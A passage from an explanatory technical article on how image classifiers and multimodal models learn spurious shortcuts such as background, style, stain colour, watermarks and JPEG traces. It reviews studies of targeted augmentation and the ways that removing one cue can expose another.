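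Changing the background while keeping the object is a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but hardly at all for some classes and by more than 50 points for others. Some of that drop may come from flaws in the edited images. Wang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on selecting difficult photographs. They fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures in which each class had a particular background colour about 80% of the time. Compared with ordinary training, CLIP's own training objective gave no meaningful protection against relying on the colour, even when the captions named it.

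CLIP may still use fewer spurious cues than some alternatives. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers, though worse at handling ambiguous words and text inside images.

Similar problems affect multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the strongest often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that weren't in the fine-tuning data, but lowered overall performance. *CDH-Bench* (March 2026) compared accuracy on pictures that contradict common sense with accuracy on matched ordinary pictures, using yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Seven of the eight models did worse on the unusual pictures in both formats, and GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy dropped by 29% in one format and 41% in the other.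 The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better on the unusual pictures in yes-or-no questions, but its accuracy dropped by 7% in multiple-choice questions.

Multimodal models can also give a sensible answer about a drawing without using it. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) showed models a sketch and asked in what order the artist had drawn its parts. The answers often matched the order people usually follow, but experiments with blank, missing or mismatched sketches showed that this knowledge came from the language model. A model's attention also located the parts of an object less accurately when photographs were turned into sparser sketches. Neither this paper nor *CDH-Bench* linked a style to an answer and then reversed the link, so a collector who wants to use such a model on cats and dogs would still need the flipped-group and paired tests.

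### Counting labels against styles

Before training, a collector can check for missing combinations by making a table with one row per label and one column per style. Suppose the cat-and-dog collector adds 400 watercolours and 100 woodcuts to the original 2,000 pictures.

| | Drawings | Photographs | Watercolours | Woodcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 950 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Dogs | 50 | 950 | 200 | 100 |
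| Share that are cats | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0% |

The collection now has four styles instead of two, but style still provides 0.61 bits of information about the label per picture, down only slightly from 0.71. The watercolours are balanced but leave the drawings and photographs as they were. The woodcuts add a new shortcut because every one shows a dog. If style and label were independent, the share of cats would be the same in every column.

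Balancing each column by discarding pictures would leave only 600 of the 2,500, and no woodcuts. Balancing them while keeping every picture would require 1,900 new ones: 900 drawn dogs, 900 photographed cats and 100 cats in woodcut. Counting each photographed cat and each drawn dog 19 times during training would require no new pictures, but a large network can memorise 50 pictures, and weighting cannot make up for the missing woodcut cats.

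Filling every cell may be impossible when there are many labels. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined the same kind of table for nouns and adjectives in a collection of 400 million web images and found most cells empty. They also trained networks to recognise two properties of simple objects, such as shape and colour, while leaving out some combinations. The networks did better on the missing combinations when trained on more combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same ones.

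A network can fill in missing cells if its description of a picture is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the style. In that case,

*u(dog, drawing) = u(dog, photograph) + u(cat, drawing) − u(cat, photograph)*,

where *u* is the list of numbers that describes the picture. The three cells on the right are enough to work out the one on the left. Uselis and colleagues proved that when descriptions add up in this way, two combinations for each object and each style can be enough for perfect generalisation to the rest. CLIP and other pretrained models did better than chance on missing combinations but still made mistakes, so their descriptions seem to add up only partly. The collector should therefore treat an empty cell as a likely source of errors and test it with real pictures.

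The collector could also generate pictures for classes that lack images in some styles. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 DomainNet photographs per class and used a diffusion model to generate pictures of each class in the other styles. Accuracy improved considerably on real clip art, paintings and sketches but little on quickdraws, probably because the diffusion model can't produce such simple doodles.

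Generators may also have trouble producing the missing combinations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had to reject some of the unusual pictures it generated. This fits a tendency of generators to fall back on familiar combinations, although some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear or badly made. The paper also regenerated its ordinary pictures with the same tool, so that signs of generation would not reveal which pictures were unusual. If the collector generates woodcuts of cats, the 100 woodcuts of dogs should go through the same generator, or signs of generation will become another cue for "cat".

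## Deciding which differences in appearance to preserve

Pencil lines don't help to tell cats from dogs in general, so randomising them removes no useful information. Some other differences in appearance are evidence of what an image shows. For example, doctors treat several colours within one mole as a warning sign of skin cancer, so a network trained on randomly coloured moles would lose a useful cue.

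*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) classifies image features by whether they are related to the label across all domains, including those with no training images, and whether they vary between domains. Two of the paper's datasets illustrate the division: photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that record passing animals, and microscope slides of tissue from several hospitals.

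| | Varies between domains | Similar in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Related to the label** | Habitat; signs of how advanced a cancer is | The animal itself |
| **Unrelated to the label** | Exact arrangement of trees; stain colour | Whether the picture is mirrored |

*Generic augmentation*, such as flipping a picture, changes only features unrelated to both the label and the domain. *Domain-invariant augmentation* randomises everything that varies between domains, including the habitat. *Targeted augmentation* randomises the trees or the stain colour but keeps the habitat and the signs of advanced cancer.

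### Chance correlations from a few domains

When training data come from only a few domains, features that are unrelated to the label in general can still predict it in those data. Suppose three hospitals supply slides, and cancers at the third tend to be more advanced. The slides also vary in 20 properties unrelated to cancer, such as whether the pink is pale or the edges are sharp. If each hospital's slides have each property with a probability of one half, any one property has a one in four chance of separating the third hospital from the other two. On average, five of the 20 will do so, and a network could use any of them as a sign of advanced cancer.

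Collecting slides from more hospitals would help, but collecting a million more from the same three wouldn't, because every new slide would have the same five properties. With ten hospitals, a property has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching the pattern of advanced cancers.

Gao and colleagues analyse this effect in a linear model. Each domain has hidden attributes whose values vary between domains with variance *τ²*. An image shows each attribute only approximately, with an error of variance *σ²*. The label is

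*y = β<sub>obj</sub> · x<sub>obj</sub> + β<sub>robust</sub> · μ<sub>robust</sub> + noise*,

where *x<sub>obj</sub>* describes the object and *μ<sub>robust</sub>* contains the informative attributes of the domain, such as its habitat. The remaining attributes don't affect the label, but with few training domains their values happen to line up with the informative ones, so the model uses them as a substitute.

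The theorems concern the *extra error*, which is the average squared error on new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Let *D* be the number of training domains, *p* the number of features that vary between domains, *γ² = τ²/σ²*, and

*K = τ²γ² ‖β<sub>robust</sub>‖² ÷ (1 + γ²)*.

| Augmentation | Extra error on new domains |
|---|---|
| None, or generic | At least *K*(1 − *D*/*p*), if *D* is smaller than *p* |
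| Targeted | Below a limit that shrinks roughly like (log *D*)/*D*, once *D* is large enough |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly *K*, for any number of training domains |

The proofs assume unlimited images from each domain, new domains drawn from the same population as the training domains, and augmentation that randomises exactly the intended features. The result for targeted augmentation also requires *γ²* to be above 1, which means that domains differ more from one another than images within a domain do. Another theorem shows that targeted augmentation beats no augmentation if few of the domain-dependent features are informative and the number of training domains is neither very small nor close to *p*.

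The simulations used *γ²* = 10, with 5 informative and 500 misleading features. For 250 training domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 50% of *K* without augmentation and at most about 3% of *K* with targeted augmentation.

*K* is the error that comes from ignoring the domain altogether. The first formula gives the same value for zero training domains, because a model that can't distinguish habitats has learned nothing about them, however many it was trained on. When *γ²* is 10, *K* is ten times the error that even the best model makes from seeing the informative attributes only approximately.

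This is a problem for the test by Ilse and colleagues, which favours augmentations that stop a second network from predicting the domain. An augmentation that hides both the habitat and the exact trees would score better on that test than one that hides only the trees, even though the habitat is useful evidence.

Generic augmentation helped in simulations with 5,000 images, because it kept the model from memorising individual images, but it didn't help with 100,000. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat no augmentation in the smaller simulation when there were few domains, so randomising too much can still be better than not augmenting when data are scarce.

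### Choosing what to vary in tumour slides

Laboratories dye tissue before putting it under a microscope. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink, but the exact shades depend on the laboratory and its scanner. Gao and colleagues used Camelyon17, a dataset of small patches from such slides, where the task is to decide whether a patch contains a tumour. Three hospitals supplied the slides for training, a fourth for choosing settings, and a fifth for the final test.

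Each hospital had as many tumour patches as normal ones, so the hospital alone didn't predict the label. But within the training hospitals, tumour patches differed from normal ones in average colour, so a network could use a colour threshold that wouldn't work at other hospitals. Stain colour is therefore worth varying during training.

Most patients at the first two hospitals also had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half at the third had later-stage cancer, and stage affects how tumours look. Like stain colour, the visible signs of stage vary between hospitals, but they remain useful at a new hospital, so an augmentation should preserve them. Mirroring a patch is harmless because it changes neither the stain colour nor the signs of stage.

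*Stain colour jitter* varies the dyes without moving or reshaping any cells. It first converts each pixel *x* from red, green and blue into amounts of dye,

*S = −log(x + ε) M<sup>−1</sup>*,

where *M* is a fixed table of how strongly each dye absorbs each colour of light, and *ε* is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It then replaces *S* with *αS + β* and converts the result back into a colour. The random number *α* is within 5% or 10% of 1, and *β* is equally close to 0. Converting the slides to greyscale would remove more of the hospital's colouring, but it would also remove the contrast between blue nuclei and pink surroundings.

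Without augmentation, a network scored 65.2% at the new hospital. It scored 75.3% with the best generic method, which applies randomly chosen standard changes such as rotation, and 90.5% with stain colour jitter. Three methods that train a network to ignore differences between domains scored between 62.3% and 64.5%. A fourth, which blends patches with the same label from different hospitals, reached 73.6%.

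These results are strong evidence for varying the stain but weaker evidence for preserving the signs of cancer stage, because none of the comparisons used the same jitter while also scrambling those signs. The choice of augmentation also mattered much less for a large pretrained network. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the slides, it scored 96.0% at the new hospital without the jitter and 97.1% with it.

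### Backgrounds that indicate the habitat

The camera-trap experiment directly tests whether preserving useful differences helps. The training photographs came from 243 cameras, and the network had to choose among 182 classes. Many of the animals are blurred, distant or partly hidden, so recognizing the setting, such as a Kenyan savanna or a Guatemalan forest, helps the network identify them.

Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto a photograph with no animals in it. In the targeted version, the new background had to come from a camera that had also recorded that species. An elephant could be pasted onto a different savanna, but not onto a background from Guatemala. The score below is macro F1, the average across classes of a measure that penalises both missed animals and false alarms.

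| Method | Score on new cameras |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% |
| Best method for ignoring domain differences | 30.3% |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3% |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% |
| Pasting onto backgrounds from the same country | 36.7% |
| Pasting onto backgrounds from cameras that recorded the species | 36.5% |

Preserving the habitat added nearly two points, and a rule based on country worked as well as one based on species. The gain was larger for bird calls, which the researchers turned into images of sound. Mixing calls with background noise from any region raised the score from 27.8% to 33.7%, while using noise from the same region raised it to 37.8%.

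Even pasting onto any background beat every generic method, so randomising too much did less harm here than it should in theory. This may be partly because the software left some of the training pictures unaltered.

Under the targeted rule, if a camera recorded only elephants, its trees will still appear only with elephants after the pasting. This does little harm on new cameras with different trees, but the network could misidentify another species that walks past the old camera. Habitat is also useful evidence only while animals stay where they usually live. Someone looking for invasive species would want a network to recognise animals outside their usual habitat, so they should probably randomise habitat too.

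Deciding which features to vary takes expert knowledge, and pasting also requires outlines of the animals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both requirements in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*. Their method splits an image into waves and partly replaces their strengths with those from an image in another domain. It keeps the waves' positions, which preserve most of the layout, then blends in some of the other image's pixels. It beat the generic methods by 3.0 points on camera traps and 4.9 points on tumour slides, and it beat the hand-designed augmentations too. But it requires unlabelled images from the new domain, which a collector may not have.

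### Restoring texture in street scenes

Texture can be the most useful cue when classes have similar shapes. Roads, pavements and patches of grass are all flat areas in the lower half of a street photograph, and their outlines do little to distinguish them. Kim, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation*, argue that restyling removes too much texture information, because real asphalt and grass look fairly similar across datasets.

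Like Eisenhardt and colleagues, they trained a ResNet-101 on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V. They restyled the scenes with ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The table shows mean intersection over union on three sets of real photographs and on SYNTHIA, another set of computer-generated streets.

| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 36.12 | 31.38 | 30.89 | 37.43 |
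| Restyled only | 39.48 | 39.21 | 43.45 | 31.96 |
| Original and restyled | 43.62 | 43.94 | 44.06 | 38.75 |
| The same, with two texture losses | 47.58 | 44.88 | 48.80 | 39.35 |

Training on restyled scenes alone helped on real streets but hurt on SYNTHIA, perhaps because the textures in the two sets of computer-generated images share some features. Adding the original scenes helped on all four datasets.

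The two extra losses are meant to teach the network about texture without making it depend on the game's particular textures. Both use the *Gram matrix*,

*G<sub>ij</sub> = F<sub>i</sub> · F<sub>j</sub>*,

where *F<sub>i</sub>* lists the values of channel *i* at every position in the image. An entry is large when two patterns tend to occur together. The matrix doesn't record where they occur, so it describes texture and leaves out layout. For the original scenes, one loss keeps the network's Gram matrices close to those of a fixed network trained on ImageNet. For the restyled scenes, the other loss pulls the entries that restyling has strengthened towards those of the photograph that supplied the style.

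The network trained only on restyled scenes mistook 27.6% of pavement and 11.6% of grassy terrain for road. The full method cut these figures to 19.6% and 6.9%. Part of that improvement must come from the original scenes alone, since they account for about half of the overall gain on Cityscapes.

Original images help here because the game's textures also indicate the right classes on real streets. In the cat-and-dog collection, the original images would bring back the pencil lines. Kim and colleagues also found that textures differ more between datasets for some classes than for others, so the best amount of original texture probably depends on the class.

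### Augmentations that help some classes and harm others

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while making a network much worse at recognising particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50s on randomly cropped ImageNet photographs. As they reduced the smallest allowed crop from the whole picture to 8% of its area, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

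They also tested standard networks on pictures with crops, missing squares or altered colours. Some classes remained recognisable at every strength, while others became hard to recognise after a small change. The same augmentation can therefore preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. This can't fully explain why augmentation helps some classes and harms others, because weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and doesn't alter the pictures, also had mixed effects across classes, helping some and harming others.

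*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that ImageNet's labels exaggerate the harm from strong cropping. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, but the original labels accept only one answer. On the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points under the original labels but by only 1 point when any correct label counted. Much of the apparent damage therefore came from models switching from one acceptable label to another. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy when any correct label counted.

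The remaining harm comes from augmented pictures of one class that look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel. Since its label is still "car", the network learns to label wheels as cars. Random colour changes tend to confuse classes that differ in colour or texture. If training includes lemons recoloured green, the network may start to label limes as lemons.

This explains why exempting the harmed classes from cropping doesn't help them. When Balestriero and colleagues tried it, accuracy on those classes kept falling. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version of the experiment, the exemption lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% with standard cropping to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead cropped less tightly in the 50 classes that the network had begun to assign wrongly to other images most often, such as "car" in the example with wheels. Accuracy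 on the harmed classes rose to 56.3%, and average accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.1 points.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a later method that also narrowed the accuracy gaps between classes on five datasets. But adjusting augmentation strength by class is risky when the aim is to remove a style shortcut. If dogs are restyled more heavily than cats, the amount of restyling may become a new cue to the label. It is safer to use one strength for both animals, train a second network with milder augmentation, and compare the two networks' mistakes class by class.

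### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Pathologists increasingly use *foundation models*, large networks trained on many unlabelled slides. These models turn each patch of a slide into a list of features, and a hospital can train a small classifier on those features with relatively few labels. The training slides often come from many hospitals, which might keep the features from revealing where a slide was made.

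Vision models trained on varied image styles still learn shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. Classifiers that used these features often made errors by matching an image to others from the same hospital that had a different diagnosis. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, an article on the trade site analytica-world, describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had sent almost only healthy samples.

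More training data seems to help, but not enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between hospitals still left a drop in performance.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured whether the diagnosis or the hospital has more influence on which patches have similar features. For each patch, they found the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, at an average distance *d<sub>SO</sub>*, and the five most similar with the other diagnosis from the same hospital, at an average distance *d<sub>OS</sub>*. The margin is

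*(d<sub>OS</sub> − d<sub>SO</sub>) ÷ (d<sub>OS</sub> + d<sub>SO</sub>)*.

If the distances are 0.2 for *d<sub>OS</sub>* and 0.3 for *d<sub>SO</sub>*, the margin is −0.2, and the hospital dominates.

The study tested 20 models on tumour patches from the Camelyon collection. A simple classifier based on similar patches identified tumours with 93% to 99% accuracy and the hospital with 91% to 100%. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the best median, the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for the worst model. A network trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was worse at identifying tumours. Training on slides therefore doesn't in itself make a network less sensitive to the hospital.

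Features that reveal which hospital an image came from aren't proof of a shortcut, since hospitals treat different patients and a classifier might not use the information. Grisi and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. A low margin is thus a useful warning sign, but margins cover only differences that someone has labelled.

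Further training can remove much of the signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. They used a *robustness index*, which is the share of the same two kinds of neighbour that match in diagnosis but not in hospital. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the features of one model, Phikon-v2, clustered by hospital, with no relation to whether a tumour was present. Afterwards they clustered by whether a tumour was present, with almost no relation to hospital. None of these hospitals had supplied slides for the fine-tuning.

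The models also became slightly better on average at other tasks, such as predicting gene activity from tissue, which fits the idea that stain and scanner differences carry little useful information. But the improvement was uneven. Phikon, an older model, reached an index of only 0.24 on Camelyon, so about three quarters of the neighbours counted in the index still came from the same hospital but had a different diagnosis.

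## Shortcuts that remain or appear after style augmentation

Phikon's features still grouped slides by hospital after fine-tuning meant to prevent it. In other cases, the targeted cue loses its influence and the network uses a different one, which may come from the restyled images themselves or be one that the restyling did not change. Faulty edits can also strengthen a shortcut.

### New cues in restyled images

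In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang and colleagues tested for shortcuts without deciding in advance whether to look for textures, shapes or colours. Any image can be split into waves of light and dark, each with its own frequency and direction. Low frequencies carry large areas and rough outlines, while high frequencies carry fine detail. The test has four steps:

1. Remove one frequency from every image of a class, such as Siamese cats, and record how much the network's loss rises.
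2. Repeat this for all the other frequencies and rank them by the rise in loss.
3. Keep only the top 5% of frequencies in every test image, including images of other classes.
4. Count how many Siamese cats the network still recognises, and how many other images it now calls Siamese cats.

A high count on both suggests a shortcut, because the network answers "Siamese cat" when it has little more than those few frequencies to use. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, with and without images from Stylized-ImageNet. They also tried AutoAugment and AugMix, which combine ordinary changes such as rotation and altered contrast. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the class's images the network still recognised, and the second is the share of other images it wrongly put in that class.

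| Training | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% / 4% | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% |
| With stylised images | 98% / 55% | 6% / 0.2% | 6% / 6% |
| With AutoAugment | 22% / 1% | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% |
| With AugMix | 34% / 3% | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% |

Training on stylised images almost eliminated the zebra shortcut, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the texture of the stripes. But the network then recognised nearly all the Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, and it also labelled more than half of the other images as Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues describe this new shortcut as based on shape. Restyling removes the texture of the fur, so a rough outline may have become the easiest remaining cue. Ordinary accuracy was 92.0% without stylised images and 91.6% with them, so it did not reveal the change in shortcuts.

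The 55% may instead reflect how the network classifies badly degraded images in general. An image that has lost 95% of its frequencies is unlike anything in the training set, but the network must still assign it a class. If it tends to choose "Siamese cat" for any such image, both figures will be high even if it doesn't use the retained frequencies to classify intact images. Testing it on images filtered to keep a random 5% of frequencies would help distinguish the two explanations.

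A shortcut based on shape can also make a network seem better at generalising to new styles. Wang and colleagues collected 700 paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of ten classes related to the original ones, such as tabby cats in place of Siamese cats and horses in place of zebras. They counted an answer as correct if it named the original class. Stylised training raised accuracy on tabby cats from 27% to 49%, but tabby cats have much the same outline as Siamese cats, so the shortcut works on them too. With only the 5% of frequencies left, the network classified 93% of the tabby cats as Siamese, along with 74% of the other pictures.

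Some of the improvement is probably real. On the intact pictures, the share of other objects that the network mistook for cats fell from 9% to 5%. If the network had relied more on a crude cat outline, that share should have risen. The new test set can't show how much of the gain came from the shortcut, because it has the same link between outline and label as the training set. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a better test would include dogs with pointed ears and cat-like outlines, in several media.

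The horses were meant to show the opposite problem. The network trained with stylised images classified none of the horses as zebras, even though its zebra shortcut had nearly disappeared. This is weak evidence of a remaining shortcut, since a lack of stripes is a good reason not to call an animal a zebra.

*DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) adapts the frequency test into a training method meant to reduce frequency shortcuts. It filters a random share of the training images so that each keeps only the frequencies that matter most for some other class. A truck might keep only the frequencies that a network uses to recognise cats, but it is still labelled "truck", so those frequencies become less predictive of cats. On small photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.5% to 81.4%, with almost no change on clean photographs. AugMix alone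 reached 83.5%, and the two together reached 84.6%. These tests measured robustness to damage, so they provide little evidence about whether the frequency shortcuts had gone.

### Cues that the restyling doesn't change

Li and colleagues used their car dataset, UrbanCars, to measure the effect of a remedy that covers only one of two known cues. Each picture shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. The cues are the background, which is a city or country scene, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, independently of the other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of them.

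Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on this mix. Accuracy was about 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues then tried a method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. With labels for the backgrounds but not the objects, this method reduced the drop for misleading backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points but increased the drop for misleading objects from 11.3 to 26.9.

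They also tested texture augmentation on ImageNet by retraining the final layer of a ResNet-50 on images restyled as in Stylized-ImageNet. They measured how much accuracy fell on restyled images, on images with a background from a random class, and on images with a watermark like the one on many training pictures of cartons. The last column shows how much the watermark raised accuracy on carton images, so a smaller number is better there too.

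| Training of the final layer | Drop from restyling | Drop from new background | Drop from watermark | Rise for cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 69.4 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 30 |
| Texture augmentation | 64.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 | 36 |
| Texture, background and watermark augmentation | 66.8 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 18 |
| The same three, with Last Layer Ensemble | 61.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10 |

Texture augmentation reduced reliance on texture but slightly increased reliance on the background and the watermark. Li and colleagues suggest that style transfer leaves the watermark visible or makes it stand out more. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the rise in watermark reliance from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures.

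In a ResNet-50 trained throughout on Stylized-ImageNet, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for an ordinary network. It cut overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. Restyling therefore seems not to have removed the watermark shortcut, and whether it made the shortcut worse depends on the measure.

*Last Layer Ensemble*, Li and colleagues' own remedy, trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation and another for unaltered images. A further classifier estimates which kind of change a test image contains and weights the final layers accordingly. A single final layer trained on all three kinds of augmentation did nearly as well on watermarks. Most of the improvement on watermarks therefore came from including them in the augmentation, which requires knowing about the watermark in advance.

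### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more heavily on the remaining cue. In the linear model described earlier, each cue's strength is its log-odds, and a cue randomised in every training image has a strength of zero. For a test group in which the content points to the right label, the margin is

*M = content + uncovered cues that point to the right label − uncovered cues that point to the wrong label*.

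The classifier gets the group right if *M* is above zero.

Suppose the content has a strength of 0.8, the texture 1.5 and a watermark 1.0. Style augmentation then randomises the texture completely.

| Test group | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the right label | 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.3 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| Texture misleads | 0.8 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
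| Watermark misleads | 0.8 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.3 | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 |
| Both mislead | 0.8 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −1.7 | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 |

The classifier previously classified pictures with a misleading watermark correctly because the texture outweighed the watermark. Without the texture, it gets them wrong, although the watermark's strength hasn't changed. The worst group's margin improved from −1.7 to −0.2, but the classifier now gets two groups wrong instead of one.

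Alavi proves that in this model, covering another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The classifier gets every group right once the content is stronger than the uncovered cues combined. Here that requires covering the watermark too, but randomising the texture alone would be enough if the watermark's strength were 0.5. Covering the strongest cue first therefore makes sense.

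The model predicts the direction of most changes in real networks. In the experiment with cats, dogs and four added cues, Alavi trained networks with every combination of covered cues and compared accuracy on each test group before and after covering one more. Nearly three quarters of the 512 comparisons showed a clear change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered cue had pointed to the right label and an uncovered cue pointed to the wrong one. Covering three of the four cues left worst-group accuracy at 22% or less, compared with 71% when all four were covered.

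Alavi found the same pattern on a variant of Waterbirds made from real photographs. The background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures, and a semi-transparent watermark matched the bird in 90%.

| Cues randomised in training | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
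| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

The losses are much smaller here, probably because the network started from ImageNet weights and was already good at recognising birds.

The largest loss came from an experiment that added eight cues to the cat and dog images. When augmentation covered four of the cues, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the uncovered cues were misleading. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got clearly worse and none improved. At least in this experiment, learning to ignore some cues did not teach the network to ignore others.

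Each cue is also harder to detect when there are many. When eight cues all indicate the same answer, changing one rarely changes the model's answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in log-odds found all eight cues in every run. This is another reason to record the log-odds when comparing a photograph of a cat with a drawing of the same cat.

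### What the linear model leaves out

The model predicts the size of the effects much less reliably. On the Waterbirds variant, the content had an average measured strength of about 4.7 and the two cues together about 3.5, so the rule predicts that the network will classify every group correctly, but it misclassified a third of the worst group. Average strength is a poor guide to pictures in which the bird is hard to recognise.

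In the experiment with four cues, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average when one more cue was covered after every misleading cue in a group had already been covered. The drop occurred mostly when the last cue was covered. This contradicted another prediction, that covering one more cue would make no difference. The animals were hard to recognise in these small photographs, so many answers had been correct only because an added cue pointed to the right one.

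In the model, the cues are also independent within each class, which may not be true of ordinary collections. Suppose the cat drawings all come from one illustration site that uses white paper and adds its own watermark. The pencil lines, the paper and the watermark then appear together, and a network can rely partly on each. If the collector removes only the pencil lines, further training can make the network rely more on the other two. This real increase in reliance may be closer to what Li and colleagues had in mind.

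### Traces of cameras and compression

Some cues are invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. JPEG compression, for example, discards some fine detail to save space, and the amount depends on the quality setting. Camera and processing settings can be correlated with what an image shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

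Stojnić and colleagues tested whether such links create shortcuts by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They compressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one, then trained a ResNet-50. As the link grew stronger, the network's features contained more information about the JPEG setting, and the setting interfered more with recognising the object. Strong links lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link.

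In ImageNet itself, the association between class and JPEG setting is weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 or more in the versions with an added link. But when Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million web images, the set with the strongest natural links between topic and camera settings produced the model that was both the most sensitive and the worst at recognising content.

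Ordinary augmentation with colour changes, blur and greyscale together greatly reduced sensitivity to these traces, both from processing and from cameras. It also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7%. These changes hide visible colour and texture too, so the gain may not all come from removing the traces.

Reducing sensitivity to one kind of trace often reduced sensitivity to others. Stojnić and colleagues added a small layer to several finished models and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. This also made the models less sensitive to resizing and to the type of camera. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' finding that reducing one shortcut strengthened others. The two results are compatible if the traces, unlike a watermark and a painted texture, all depend on similar fine detail, because hiding that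 detail would then hide several cues at once.

In the cat-and-dog collection, the drawings probably went through an illustration site's software and the photographs through phones. Compressing every training picture with a randomly chosen JPEG setting would be an easy precaution. When Stojnić and colleagues did this to ImageNet without linking the settings to classes, the network's features contained almost no information about the setting.

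Training on generated images doesn't avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression as one trained on ordinary photographs. The generator may have reproduced traces that accompanied each kind of object in its training data. If so, redrawing every cat and dog with a diffusion model could introduce traces that differ between the two animals.

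### Edits that change the object

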